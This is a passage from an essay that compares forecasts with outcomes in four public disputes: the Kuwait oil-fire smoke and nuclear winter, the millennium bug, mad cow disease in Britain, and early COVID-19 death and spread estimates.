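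Near the Kuwait oil fires, the forecast of darkness and cold was right. About 100 km away, the thickest smoke had an optical depth of 2 to 3 and let through only about 10% of the sunlight. Temperatures in Kuwait were at times about 11°C below normal, and Bahrain had its coldest May on record. But the monsoon did not disappear, and Hobbs and Radke judged the global effect insignificant.

- The fires burned efficiently and produced about a twentieth as much soot as some worst-case predictions.
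- The smoke was paler than expected. Brine came up with the oil, and salt made up about 30% of the particles by mass.
- The smoke stayed low. Sunlight heated it by about 25°C a day near noon, which should have made it rise, but stable layers of air held most of it down.
- The particles attracted water, so clouds and rain removed them within days.

The third reason was the most damaging to Sagan's forecast, which relied on self-lofting to carry the smoke above the rain. Herring, in *Radiative properties, dynamics, and chemical evolution of the smoke*, calculated momentary heating rates of up to 90°C a day, but the smoke still generally stayed below 6 km. Firefighters also put out the last well in November, although some early estimates had been three years.

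Singer was right about the outcome and the rain but wrong about the height, as the bottom of the plume was often above the level he had said the smoke would reach. The best forecasts got much less airtime. British and German teams with more detailed models of the winds had predicted local cooling and no effect on the monsoon. Richard Small, at a Californian research firm, had said most of the smoke would rise only two miles (about 3 km), which it did. In his book *The Demon-Haunted World*, Sagan later listed the Kuwait forecast among his own mistakes.

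### What Kuwait could test

Turco told Discover that comparisons with nuclear winter were irrelevant because the wells produced less than 1% of the smoke of a full-scale nuclear war. This defence is weak, since he had used the same methods to forecast the effects of both, and his Kuwait forecasts were exaggerated on both points tested.

Measurements of the Kuwait oil fires tested two assumptions in the nuclear winter calculations, about soot and rain. Recent calculations had assumed that about 6% of burning petroleum turns into soot. Hobbs and Radke measured 1.6% and 2.8% in two burning pools of oil, which they thought most resembled the fires of a nuclear war. Petroleum accounted for about 34% of the soot in the calculations, so using the Kuwait figures reduces the total by 18 to 25%. That reduction is real, but much smaller than the existing uncertainty about how much would burn. Turco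 and colleagues had also assumed that rain would quickly remove only 10 to 25% of the smoke, but the Kuwait smoke mixed with water far more readily than expected.

The oil fires in Kuwait could not show whether smoke from a burning city would reach the stratosphere, because hundreds of wells spread over a desert do not combine their heat. In a firestorm, many fires merge and feed a single column of rising air. The 1943 firestorm in Hamburg sent smoke to an estimated height of 9 to 12 km.

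Wildfires have since provided evidence of self-lofting. The National Academies report that smoke from the Australian fires of 2019–20 entered the stratosphere at about 14 km, then rose to 30 km as the sun heated it. Models reproduced that rise with smoke containing only about 2.5% black carbon, the part that absorbs most light. Kuwait's smoke was 15 to 20% soot but did not reach the stratosphere, which suggests that starting height matters more than soot content. Smoke from an earlier wildfire stayed in the stratosphere for more than eight months, about 40% less than researchers had first calculated, according to Popular Science's *Recent wildfire smoke was so devastating*. Sagan's mechanism was therefore real, but he had applied it to smoke that started too low.

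### The argument since 2007

Research revived in 2007, when Toon and Turco, from the original group, worked with Alan Robock and others to model a smaller war in which 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs exploded over cities in India and Pakistan. They assumed that 5 million tonnes of black carbon would reach the upper troposphere, just below the stratosphere. They calculated that the globe would cool by 1.25°C and precipitation would decrease by 10%, with effects lasting about ten years.

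In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, simulated the fires from a similar war. They found that 0.20 to 0.24 million tonnes of soot rose above 12 km, and that its effect on climate was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. When they put 5 million tonnes into their own climate model, they got a cooling of up to 2°C. The two groups therefore agreed fairly well about what a given amount of soot would do, but differed by a factor of more than twenty about how much would rise that high. Much of that gap comes from their assumptions about fuel, since Reisner's group used a generic American suburb and Toon's used densely populated city districts.

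Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that university scientists tend to find severe effects, while scientists at the weapons laboratories tend to play them down, as the physicist Edward Teller did in the 1980s when he called Sagan a "propagandizer". Ross thinks this reflects the laboratories' stake in nuclear weapons. The laboratories do have that stake, but Sagan's side also wanted disarmament, and the results don't divide neatly by employer. A 2020 study from Livermore, Teller's laboratory, found negligible effects if the smoke stopped at 2 to 4 km and larger ones as the fires grew more intense. An outsider would learn more from each group's assumptions about the fuel for the fires than from who employed it.

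Congress asked the National Academies to review the subject, and their report appeared in June 2025. The committee did no modelling of its own and mostly declined to say which studies were more credible. It found that the climate system was relatively well understood, and that the greatest uncertainties were about the fires, their smoke and how societies would respond. It recommended that research groups run their models on the same set of wars and compare the results. The committee also noted that plausible wars are now far smaller than those in the 1980s studies. That doesn't mean the critics who declared the theory dead were right. Ross reports more recent calculations in which even today's American and Russian arsenals could cool the Earth as much as the last ice age did. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

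### The two-digit year

No one doubted the cause of the millennium bug. To save memory, early programmers had stored years as two digits, so that 1999 was 99 and 2000 would be 00. A program that worked out the age of someone born in 1960 by subtraction would get 39 in 1999 and −60 a year later. Other programs would sort new records as the oldest or reject a valid bank card as expired. Programmers could fix a system by rewriting every year with four digits or, more cheaply, by adding a rule that, for example, 00 to 29 meant the 2000s and everything else the 1900s.

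Experts disagreed about how many systems would fail and whether failures would spread from one system to another. Edward Yourdon, a respected authority on software design, published *Time Bomb 2000* with his daughter Jennifer in 1998. It advised readers on how to cope if services such as electricity and banking failed for days, a month, a year or ten years. Edward Yardeni, chief economist at Deutsche Bank's American investment bank, put the chance of a global recession at 70%, and he deserves some credit for giving a number he could be judged by.

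The sceptics included Ross Anderson, a computer security specialist at Cambridge, who examined his university's systems in 1999 and found few faults that would cause serious trouble. He had difficulty interesting journalists in his findings. John Quiggin, an Australian economist, also argued before 2000 that the danger was overstated.

Estimates of the worldwide cost ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion, with about $100 billion of it in the United States. Some of that money was spent on new computers that firms would soon have needed anyway. On January 1, 2000, electricity, telephones and banks kept working almost everywhere, and no recession followed that could be attributed to the date fault. But the fault made a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculate pregnant women's ages until May, and more than 150 women received a wrong estimate of their risk of having a baby with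 Down's syndrome.

### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

Both sides of the millennium bug debate would have predicted a quiet New Year in a country that repaired its computers, either because the repairs had removed a large danger or because the danger had been small all along. This is the preparedness paradox, and the way to resolve it is to look at places that did little to prepare.

Quiggin made that comparison in *The Y2K Scare* (2005). Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent far less than the United States, Britain or Australia but had no more trouble. An estimated 1.5 million small American firms had done nothing to prepare, yet on the first working day of 2000 the government's Small Business Administration received only about 40 calls about computer problems, roughly the usual number. Many American schools were also unprepared and opened normally. Quiggin added that many programs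 handle future dates, so many of the failures should have come in 1999, when numerous organisations began their 2000 financial year, but few did. He concluded that for most systems it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke.

Defenders of the repairs have three good replies. The most fragile programs were old, custom-built ones in large banks, insurers and government departments, and a small shop with a new personal computer had no such programs. Russia depended less on computers than America did. Laggards, including those in Italy, still received fixes because suppliers such as Microsoft and IBM corrected their products for customers everywhere.

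Some invented numbers show how much the last reply could weaken the evidence. Suppose an unprepared country had a 50% chance of serious disruption if the alarmists were right and a 2% chance if the sceptics were right. One unprepared country that escaped serious disruption would then shift the odds towards the sceptics by 98 to 50, or about two to one, and three independent ones would shift them by about 7.5 to one. Now suppose that free corrections from suppliers had already cut the alarmists' 50% to 10%. Three such countries would then be very weak evidence, shifting the odds by only 1.3 to one.

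The suppliers' corrections do not excuse the most alarming forecasts, though. Yourdon and Yardeni knew about them and still expected severe disruption, partly because so many countries and small firms were behind. They had also warned about the chips built into power stations and factories, many of which nobody ever checked. The quiet in Italy and Russia is strong evidence against them on those points. It is much weaker evidence that a large bank could have left its old programs alone. Quiggin's advice to wait for failures would have been reckless there, because an error in millions of accounts may go unnoticed for months, as the Sheffield error did.

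Quiggin argued that managers overspent because they risked blame for a disaster if they repaired too little, but risked nothing if they repaired too much. The health secretary had reasoned in much the same way about swine flu in 1976.

Engineers who remember finding and correcting faults still cite the uneventful night as proof that their work succeeded, while sceptics cite it as proof that most of the work was unnecessary. Each side can be right about different machines. A better test, available before the date, was to set the clock forward on an unrepaired copy of a system and record what broke and how badly. Many organisations did this to find their own faults, but few published the results.

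## Mad cow disease in Britain, 1986 to the 2000s

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in November 1986, and it soon became known as mad cow disease. If people could catch it from beef, they might carry it for decades before falling ill, so a few years without human cases were weak evidence that beef was safe. Unlike the millennium bug, BSE had no set date on which everyone would find out who was right. The government told the public for most of a decade that beef was safe, but in March 1996 it announced that people had probably died from eating it.

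### How cattle caught it

BSE belongs to a group of diseases in which the prion protein in the brain folds into the wrong shape. The misfolded copies, called prions, make normal copies misfold too, and the damage spreads until the brain is full of tiny holes. Ordinary cooking does not destroy prions. The group also includes scrapie, which affects sheep, and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD), which kills about one person in a million each year, most of them elderly.

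Cattle caught BSE from their feed. Rendering plants cooked slaughterhouse waste into meat and bone meal, which farmers fed to cattle for protein. The brain of one infected cow could therefore infect many others, whose remains went into later batches of meal. A cow took about five years to fall ill, and farmers sent most cattle to slaughter before then, so many infected animals looked healthy when they entered the food supply.

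The main reason for thinking people were safe was scrapie. The British had eaten sheep with scrapie for more than 200 years, and CJD was no more common in Britain than in countries without scrapie. Government vets believed that BSE was scrapie that had crossed into cattle through feed. If so, BSE should be harmless to people too.

People had eaten mutton for two centuries, which was good evidence that scrapie, a prion disease of sheep, did not infect humans, but weak evidence that BSE would not. Nobody had shown that BSE came from scrapie, and the official inquiry later rejected the idea. Even if BSE had come from scrapie, it might still have been able to infect humans, because laboratory experiments had already found that passing a prion disease through a new species can change which animals it infects next.

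Officials had little other evidence. The European Environment Agency points out that nobody knew which tissues carried the infection or whether a small enough dose was harmless, and that no test could detect the disease in a live animal before it showed symptoms.

### How "most unlikely" became "safe"

In April 1988 ministers appointed a committee of four scientists under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist. None of the four specialised in prion diseases. They reported in February 1989 that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health, but that if they were wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious".

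This conditional judgement attached a low probability to a very large harm. British ministers mostly used it as a reason not to worry, although President Ford's advisers had chosen to act when they faced the same combination with swine flu in 1976.

When the Southwood report came out, John MacGregor, the agriculture minister, gave Parliament its reassuring conclusion, according to Hansard (1989), the official record of debates. On April 4 an opposition member, Ron Davies, asked about the danger from cattle that were infected but not yet visibly ill. The question mattered because the government was then removing only sick animals from the food supply. According to Hansard, a junior minister, Donald Thompson, replied that the report had concluded that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health. He gave no assessment of his own and left out the warning about what would follow if the committee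 was wrong. By May 1990 the government's chief medical officer was saying that everyone could eat British beef safely.

The committee bears some of the blame. In 1999 Southwood admitted that the report had played down the possibility that vaccines, some of which were made with cattle products, might transmit BSE. FWi's *Health Dept played down BSE threat* (1999), from a farming news service, reports that the committee feared a stronger warning would lead people to refuse vaccines and die as a result. That fear was reasonable, but readers of the report could not tell when the committee used "remote" as a scientific estimate and when it used the word to keep people calm.

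### Three precautions and their gaps

The government did act, and earlier than its reassurances might suggest. Each of its main measures left a gap.

| Measure | Start | What still got through |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on feeding cattle and sheep remains to cattle and sheep | July 1988 | Traces of meal from pig and poultry feed made in the same mills |
| Slaughter of cattle with symptoms | August 1988 | Infected cattle that still looked healthy |
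| Ban on brain, spinal cord and certain other offal in human food | November 1989 | Pieces of spinal cord that slaughterhouse workers left on the carcass |

The gap in the feed ban mattered because a gram or less of infected brain could infect a calf. Tens of thousands of cattle born after the ban developed BSE. Until February 1990, the slaughter policy also gave farmers an incentive to sell an animal at the first odd symptom, because they could get the full price that way but received only half the animal's value if it proved to have the disease.

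MacGregor told Parliament that the feed ban took effect as soon as scientists had identified feed as the probable source, but Southwood recalled in *'Too secret...too late'* that the ban was at first to last only six months and that his committee had to press ministers to make it indefinite. He thought the agriculture ministry had been too soft on industry and had read the scientific advice too optimistically. The ministry was responsible for both the prosperity of farming and food safety, so outsiders had reason to discount its reassurances even if they knew no biology.

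The offal ban was the most important measure for protecting people, because it covered the healthy-looking cattle that Davies had asked about. The Southwood committee had advised keeping such offal out of baby food only, but ministers went further. Yet in June 1989, according to Hansard, MacGregor still described precautions as "extreme prudence" against a risk the experts regarded as remote.

### The dissenters

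Richard Lacey, a microbiologist at the University of Leeds, was the best-known critic. He argued that nobody could rule out infection through food and that the government should slaughter every herd in which a case had occurred. He warned that, in the worst case, Britain could lose much of a generation. In July 1990 a parliamentary committee dismissed his evidence as a mixture of science and science fiction. Another critic, the retired neuropathologist Helen Grant, had objected early on to cattle brain in food.

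The evidence supported Lacey on the main point, that the scrapie argument did not justify the confidence ministers placed in it. He had much less support for the size of the disaster he described. The parliamentary committee had good reason to doubt his numbers, but it should have recognised that his objection to the scrapie argument did not depend on them.

### A cat in 1990 and ten patients in 1996

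In May 1990 vets in Bristol reported that a Siamese cat had died of a spongiform brain disease. Nobody had recorded such a disease in a domestic cat before, although cats had presumably been eating sheep with scrapie for as long as people had. The case came close to distinguishing between two explanations of BSE. If BSE was only scrapie in a new host, it should have gone on sparing cats, whereas a disease that had changed in cattle might infect them.

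A single case in a cat could have been a coincidence, and officials said there was no proof of a link with BSE. The case did not show that people were susceptible, but it removed much of the reason for thinking they were not, and dozens more cases in cats followed. Official assurances became firmer even as the evidence for them weakened. Within a week of the news, John Gummer, who had replaced MacGregor as agriculture minister, tried to feed his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of the cameras, in what Prospect calls the iconic image of the scandal.

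That same month the government set up a unit in Edinburgh to look for changes in the pattern of CJD, as Southwood's committee had recommended. The unit cost very little compared with slaughtering herds, and what it found settled the dispute. By early 1996 it had identified ten patients who were far younger than usual and had a pattern of brain damage that its pathologists had never seen. On March 20 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the offal ban. Experiments over the following year found that the new disease, variant CJD, had the same molecular signature as BSE and behaved the same way in mice.

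### The Phillips Inquiry

A public inquiry led by a judge, Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000. It found that ministers believed the risk was remote and were preoccupied with preventing a panic, but it did not find that they had lied. According to The Independent, the report said that officials could see objectively that there might be a risk, but "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen".

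This belief weakened the precautions. For the offal ban to work, slaughterhouse workers had to cut out every piece of spinal cord and inspectors had to check that they did. People who kept hearing that the ban was excessively cautious had little reason to be thorough. The inquiry wrote in its recommendations that "Uncertainty can justify action", and said that advisory committees should not water down their risk assessments to avoid alarming the public.

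Southwood's fear about vaccines is the hardest case for that last rule, because people who are frightened away from vaccination can die. The inquiry's answer is still better, because a committee can state the risk of a vaccine together with the larger risk of going without it, and ministers who know the true estimate can quietly order manufacturers to find safer ingredients.

### From 63 deaths to 136,000

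Once it was clear that people could catch BSE, experts disagreed about how many would die. In 2000 a group led by the epidemiologist Roy Anderson estimated that the eventual British toll would be between 63 and 136,000. Anderson later told Prospect that the group had not known how infectious the meat was or how long the disease took to appear.

A simplified calculation shows how much the second unknown, the incubation period, mattered. By the end of 2000, variant CJD had killed 84 people in Britain. Suppose everyone it would ever kill had been infected in 1989, at about the peak of exposure. *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) puts the average incubation period at about 12 years, with a standard deviation of 3.4. About 42% of the victims would then have died within 11 years, so 84 deaths would imply a final total of about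 200. If the average were 24 years and the standard deviation also doubled, only about 0.35% would have died by then, and the same 84 deaths would imply a total of about 24,000.

Nobody could choose between these two totals using the death count for 2000, but two more years of data made the choice much easier. The shorter incubation period implied about 47 more deaths by the end of 2002 and the longer one about 350, and the actual number was 37.

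Anderson's group used a far more detailed model, but its forecasts narrowed for the same reason. *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK* (Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, 2003) gives the upper limit for future deaths after each year's data came in.

| Deaths counted up to the end of | Upper limit for future deaths |
|---|---|
| 2000 | about 50,000 |
| 2001 | about 7,000 |
| 2002 | 540 |

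Their best estimate was now 40 more deaths, with a lower limit of 9. Ingham (2003) reported this estimate for the news agency Agence France-Presse in May 2003, alongside the figure of 136,000 from three years earlier. Britain's total of 178 cases means about 57 more people died after 2002, so the forecast was good.

A rival group at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine had already argued in 2001 that vCJD would kill no more than a few thousand people. Its model allowed for millions of infections, but only if the average incubation period was longer than a human life, in which case most of those infected would die of other causes first. The group was right about the upper limit, but it also expected about 100 deaths a year, and the worst year had 28. Infection Control Today's *New Study `Optimistically' Estimates vCJD Death Toll* reported that the other group had estimated a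 toll "closer to 136,000", which was the top of that group's range.

Alarming claims lost their conditions as easily as Southwood's reassuring one had. In January 2002 researchers at Imperial College calculated that BSE in sheep might cause between 110 and 150,000 deaths. Neil Ferguson, who led the work, said they had not tried to estimate how likely it was that sheep had BSE. FWi reported this in its article but left it out of the headline, *CJD from sheep could kill thousands*. Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths raised similar problems in 2020, though over weeks.

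### The second wave that has not come

More data did not always improve the forecasts. Researchers tested 8,318 appendixes removed in the 1990s and found abnormal prion protein in one, which suggested that many people were carrying the infection without symptoms. When Ghani and colleagues added this result to their model, the best estimate of future deaths rose from 40 to 100 and the upper limit from 540 to 2,600. Later surveys found the protein in about one in every 2,000 to 4,000 appendixes.

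In *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic*, Garske and Ghani (2010) forecast a long tail of cases, some from blood transfusions and some in people whose prion protein gene differed from that of earlier victims. Their median forecast was 390 future cases, with a range from 84 to 3,000. About 40% of people of European ancestry have the version of the gene called MM, as did every confirmed victim whose genes doctors had tested by then. In other prion diseases, people with a different version have sometimes fallen ill only after 40 or 50 years.

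Almost none of these cases has appeared. The last British patient died in 2016 and was the only confirmed victim without the MM version. The appendix results now look like a poor guide to future cases, because surveys also found the protein in samples from before BSE and in people born after the strictest food controls began. Roberts and colleagues estimate a 48% chance that Britain will have no further cases and expect 2.7 on average. Their pessimistic scenario projects 65 more, with five or six between 2024 and 2026, but none had appeared by September 2025.

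The government was therefore wrong about whether people could catch BSE, and Lacey was wrong about how many would die of it. The true figure was near the bottom of Anderson's range, but the top of that range was 2,000 times the bottom, so it was of little use to ministers for planning. It did justify keeping up the precautions while the final death toll was unknown. Since 1999, for example, British blood services have filtered white cells out of donated blood. Three people who had received transfusions before then later developed variant CJD from them, and nobody has found a case from blood given since.

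The death toll was low with the earlier feed and offal bans in place, so it does not show that the bans were unnecessary. Nobody can say how many lives they saved, because people in no comparable country ate as much infected beef without such bans.

A late wave would also be harder to spot now. The 2016 patient's illness looked more like ordinary CJD than the variant form, and only a brain examination can tell the two apart for certain. Twenty years ago, pathologists examined the brain in 70 to 80% of suspected CJD deaths in Britain, but they now do so in fewer than 10%.

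## How far COVID-19 would spread and how many it would kill, January to April 2020

Estimates of the final toll from variant CJD took about seven years to settle, but in early 2020 governments had weeks to decide what to do about a new coronavirus. Chinese officials confirmed on January 20 that it was spreading from person to person in Wuhan. Experts disagreed about whether health services could contain it, how many people already had it without knowing, and what share of those infected would die. Much better evidence arrived in April and May, after most governments had made their largest decisions.

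### Whether isolation could stop it

At the end of January there were about 10,000 known cases and 213 deaths. SARS was the encouraging precedent. Health services had ended the spread of that related virus in 2003 by isolating patients, which worked because people with SARS passed it on mainly when they were very ill.

Whether it would work again depended on two numbers. One was the basic reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects when nobody is immune or taking precautions. Imperial College London put it at 2.6 on January 25, according to Windows on Theory, a blog that later reviewed what experts had posted and when. An outbreak shrinks only if each patient infects fewer than one other person, so officials had to prevent more than 1 − 1/2.6, or about 62%, of infections.

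The other number is the share of infections that patients pass on before they have symptoms. In *Nature Medicine* that April, He and colleagues estimated it at 44%. If so, isolating every patient as soon as symptoms began would prevent at most 56% of infections, and each patient would still infect about 1.1 others. But the estimate had a wide range, and at the low end, 25%, the same policy would have stopped the outbreak. At 44%, officials also had to find patients' contacts and quarantine them before those contacts fell ill, which is much easier with a hundred cases than with a hundred thousand.

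In January nobody had an estimate of how much of the spread came from people without symptoms, and the first published evidence that they could spread the virus was weak. German doctors reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that a visitor from Shanghai had infected a businessman near Munich while she felt well. They had not spoken to her, and when health officials did, she described having had mild symptoms at the time. Sceptics could reasonably discount the case, but that did not justify assuming that the virus, like SARS, rarely spread before symptoms appeared.

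Outsiders who were alarmed early knew little that the experts didn't. The blog Windows on Theory compared Imperial's posts with those of Robin Hanson, an economist known for unconventional views. Hanson saw in early February that the virus would spread widely, but the blog found nothing in his posts up to February 13 that a reader could not have learned from the experts.

Experts were still unsure how bad the outbreak would get. *Disease modelers gaze into their computers to see the future of Covid-19* reported that one team's projections of cases in Wuhan differed eightfold. In early March, specialists quoted in The Washington Post's *How bad will the coronavirus outbreak get in the U.S.?* (2020) thought the outbreak might match the flu pandemic of 1957 but was unlikely to be as catastrophic as that of 1918. On March 11 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. That day Marc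 Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, told reporters that everywhere in America, either people knew of many cases or "we haven't looked", according to a transcript from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health (2020).

### Seven deaths on a cruise ship

The WHO was reporting that 3.4% of known patients had died. Because most countries tested mainly seriously ill people, the infection fatality rate, meaning the share of all infected people who die, had to be lower. How much lower depended on how many mild infections had gone untested. Stanford professors Eran Bendavid and Jay Bhattacharya argued in Stanford FSI's *Is the Coronavirus as Deadly as They Say?* that the epidemic could kill 20,000 people or 2 million, depending on the true rate.

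The Diamond Princess, a cruise ship quarantined off Japan in February, offered a way around the problem because doctors had tested nearly everyone on board. John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist known for exposing weak medical research, used the ship's data in *A fiasco in the making?* (Ioannidis 2020), an article published by the health news site STAT on March 17.

1. Seven of the 700 infected passengers and crew had died, or 1.0%.
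2. Most of them were elderly. Adjusting for the ages of the American population gave 0.125%.
3. Seven deaths is a very small number, so the true rate could be five times lower or five times higher.
4. Some patients might still die, and tourists might be healthier or sicker than other people. A reasonable range was therefore 0.05% to 1%.

With a fatality rate of 0.05%, the virus would be less deadly than seasonal flu, and Ioannidis thought locking down the world might then be "totally irrational". He wanted governments to test random samples of the population before committing to months of restrictions.

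The range reflected the uncertainty, but 0.125% was probably too low even on what people knew in March. More of the ship's patients died later, as Ioannidis had said they might. The toll roughly doubled, and the same method would then have given about 0.25%. Science News' *Cruise ship outbreak helps pin down how deadly the new coronavirus is* described a different calculation from the same ship, which put the rate in China at about 0.5%, even though China has a smaller share of old people than the United States.

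A hypothetical calculation did the most harm to Ioannidis's reputation. If 1% of Americans caught the virus and 0.3% of those infected died, he wrote, about 10,000 people would die, which might go unnoticed in an ordinary flu season. Two years later, Science-Based Medicine's *This would translate to about 10,000 deaths* criticized him for that figure. It was not a failed forecast, because he had offered it as a hypothetical. But he gave no reason to think only 1% of Americans would be infected, and the total depended on that assumption at least as much as on the death rate.

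Lipsitch (2020), in *We know enough now to act decisively against Covid-19*, replied on the same site the next day. He agreed that the data were poor and that nobody knew the death rate, but he argued from the number of severe cases, which hospitals had already seen. That number is the number of infections multiplied by the risk to each infected person, so he did not need to know either figure and did not use the cruise ship. At the peak in Wuhan, critical cases were so numerous that a similar proportion in the United States would have filled every intensive care bed in the country.

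Lipsitch explained why the spread would not stop early. With a reproduction number of about 2, cases double with each round of infection until nearly half the population is immune (1 − 1/2). He thought that in countries that tested well, true infections were perhaps twice the number observed, still far below half the population. If countries relaxed their controls, the epidemic would start growing again.

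Putting Ioannidis's death rates together with each man's assumption about spread shows where they differed. The figures are for a population of 330 million.

| Share of infected people who die | Deaths if 1% catch it | Deaths if 50% catch it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1,650 | 82,500 |
| 0.3% | 9,900 | 495,000 |
| 1% | 33,000 | 1,650,000 |

A reader who accepted Ioannidis's middle figure for the death rate should still have expected about half a million deaths without controls. Better fatality data would have raised or lowered the total within the right-hand column, but only a reason to expect the virus to stop spreading could have justified a total in the left-hand column. Ioannidis asked whether a rise from 68 American deaths to 680,000 was "a realistic scenario, or bad science fiction", and the official count passed 680,000 about eighteen months later.

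His argument about the restrictions themselves was stronger. Nobody knew in March 2020 how well school closures worked or what a year of them would do to children, and Lipsitch conceded that he could hardly imagine months or years of intense social distancing. Undark's *On Covid-19, a Respected Science Watchdog Raises Eyebrows* (2020) also noted that estimates of a new disease's death rate usually fall as doctors learn more. This pattern made a death rate below 3.4% very likely, but it was not evidence that the rate was as low as flu's.

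### Report 9 and the Oxford paper

Lipsitch's reasoning left open one hopeful possibility. If the virus had already infected half the population, the surge in severe cases would be the worst part of an epidemic that was about to end. Two British groups published opposing answers to whether it had spread that far, within about a week of each other.

On March 16 Neil Ferguson's modelling team at Imperial released *Report 9*. It assumed that each patient would infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infected people would die. If nobody changed their behaviour, about 81% of people would catch the virus. This is well above the share needed for herd immunity, because a fast-growing epidemic keeps infecting people after it reaches that level. Multiplying these figures by Britain's 65 million people gives about 475,000 deaths. The full model, which accounted for age, gave 510,000, with 2.2 million in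 the United States. Isolating patients and protecting the elderly would only halve the deaths, and hospitals would still need many times more intensive care beds than they had. The report concluded that governments had to reduce new infections and keep them low, possibly until a vaccine arrived.

Just over a week later, José Lourenço, Sunetra Gupta and colleagues at Oxford posted a paper that fitted a much simpler model to the first few weeks of deaths in Britain and Italy. Early deaths alone cannot distinguish a deadly virus that has infected few people from a mild one that has infected many. The Oxford group showed that the British figures were compatible with as many as 68% of the population having been infected by March 19, if only about one person in a thousand was vulnerable to severe disease. Newspapers reported that half the country might already be infected. The group mainly called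 for antibody surveys to find out how many people had been infected.

That was the right test because antibodies stay in the blood after an infection. A survey of randomly chosen people would find them in a few percent of the population if Imperial's death rate was about right, and in roughly half if the Oxford scenario was. Both models fit the deaths so far but led to opposite advice. The survey would therefore have been one of the most valuable measurements anyone could have made in March, but Britain had no reliable antibody test ready to use.

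### What the antibody surveys found

The first widely discussed antibody survey misled people. In early April, Bendavid, Bhattacharya, Ioannidis and others tested 3,330 volunteers in Santa Clara County, California, and 50 tested positive. After adjusting for who had volunteered, they estimated that 2.5 to 4.2% of the county had been infected, more than 50 times the number of known cases. That implied a death rate of 0.12 to 0.2% among infected people, close to what Ioannidis had calculated from the outbreak on the Diamond Princess cruise ship.

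Critics pointed out that the test had wrongly flagged 2 of 401 blood samples known to be free of the virus. With so few samples, the true false positive rate could have been as high as 1.8%, which would produce about 60 false positives among 3,330 people who had never been infected. The survey's 50 positives were therefore compatible with almost no infection, and they left open whether the death rate was high or low.

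Larger surveys in places with more infection avoided most of this problem. After one of the worst outbreaks in Europe, Spain tested more than 60,000 people in randomly chosen households between April 27 and May 11 and found antibodies in about 5%. In England, a survey of about 100,000 volunteers in June and July found antibodies in 6% of adults. The researchers calculated that about 0.9% of infected people had died, the figure *Report 9* had assumed.

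Defenders of the Oxford scenario replied that some people clear the virus without making detectable antibodies. That could have been true of some people, but for half the population to have been infected, it would have had to be true of about nine in ten infected people. The death count alone later ruled out the extreme version of the scenario, in which one Briton in a thousand was vulnerable to severe disease. In that case the virus could have killed at most about 67,000 people, but by the end of 2020 it had killed more than 75,000.

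A similar check was already possible by the end of April, when about one in 500 New York City residents had died of COVID-19. Even if every resident had caught the virus, the death rate there could not have been below 0.2%, so simple arithmetic was enough to show that 0.05% was no longer tenable.

*Report 9* is harder to score because its most quoted number, 510,000 deaths, assumed that nobody would react to the epidemic. People who later compared that number with the actual toll and called the forecast absurd were misled by the preparedness paradox, in which successful precautions make the original warning look exaggerated. England had about 48,000 deaths in the first wave, when about 6% of adults were infected. At the same death rate, infecting 81% would have killed more than 600,000. This rough estimate is too high, because early outbreaks in care homes killed many of the people most at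 risk, but it gives no sign that Imperial had exaggerated. The report had much weaker support for implying that a country could switch restrictions on and off for a year or more, which no one had ever tried. Gupta, Bhattacharya and a third scientist later drafted the Great Barrington Declaration against general lockdowns.

### What the modellers expected

Several groups asked experts for numerical forecasts early in the pandemic, so there is a better record of how accurate the experts were than for any earlier dispute. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports 13 weekly surveys of American specialists in modelling infectious disease, run between February 18 and May 11, 2020. In all, 41 people took part, about 19 in a typical week. Each gave a range or a set of probabilities, and the researchers averaged these into a combined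 forecast.

The combined forecast of cases at the end of the week was too low by an average of 51% in the first four surveys, and off by an average of 2.5% in the next nine. By then the modellers were getting weekly feedback on their earlier answers, and growth was slowing, which makes forecasting easier. In the first five surveys, the typical expert scored worse than an imaginary forecaster who gave equal probability to every value anyone had suggested.

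A notorious survey question from mid-March asked experts how many cases the United States would have reported by March 29. Their average answer was 20,000, and the actual count was 122,653, according to *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts versus Metaculus forecasts*. The group thought there was an 80% chance of a figure between 10,500 and 81,500, according to a summary by the blog Power Line. Because cases were doubling every three days, an estimate that was too low by a factor of six was only about eight days behind. Reported cases also depended on how quickly laboratories expanded testing, which the experts could not know.

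Only 3 of the 18 experts gave an 80% range that included the outcome. They were all forecasting the same number, so one unusual outcome could fall outside most of their ranges even if each range was sensible. We should expect about 14 ranges to include it only if the experts' errors were independent. The better evidence of overconfidence is that many experts gave ranges so narrow that they left almost no chance of the actual number.

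The same community did considerably better on deaths. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, McAndrew and Reich's combined forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and about a 45% chance of more than 250,000. The actual total was 336,802, which fell within the combined 90% range in all five surveys that included the question. Those ranges were wide (the one for March 16 began at 6,000), but a health minister who read the mid-March forecast would still have known that a quarter of a million deaths was about as likely as not. A computer model that the federal government was using in late March predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

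The experts greatly underestimated the number of hidden infections. They estimated that testing had found between 6 and 16% of all American infections. Models built a year later, with far more data, suggest that the share may have been as low as 0.1% in early March. Ioannidis had warned that countries might be undercounting infections by a factor of 300, and for those weeks he may have been closer to the truth than most modellers. Missed infections can mean that a disease is milder than it looks or that it has already spread further than it seems, and in March 2020 the wider spread mattered more.

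### Experts and the public

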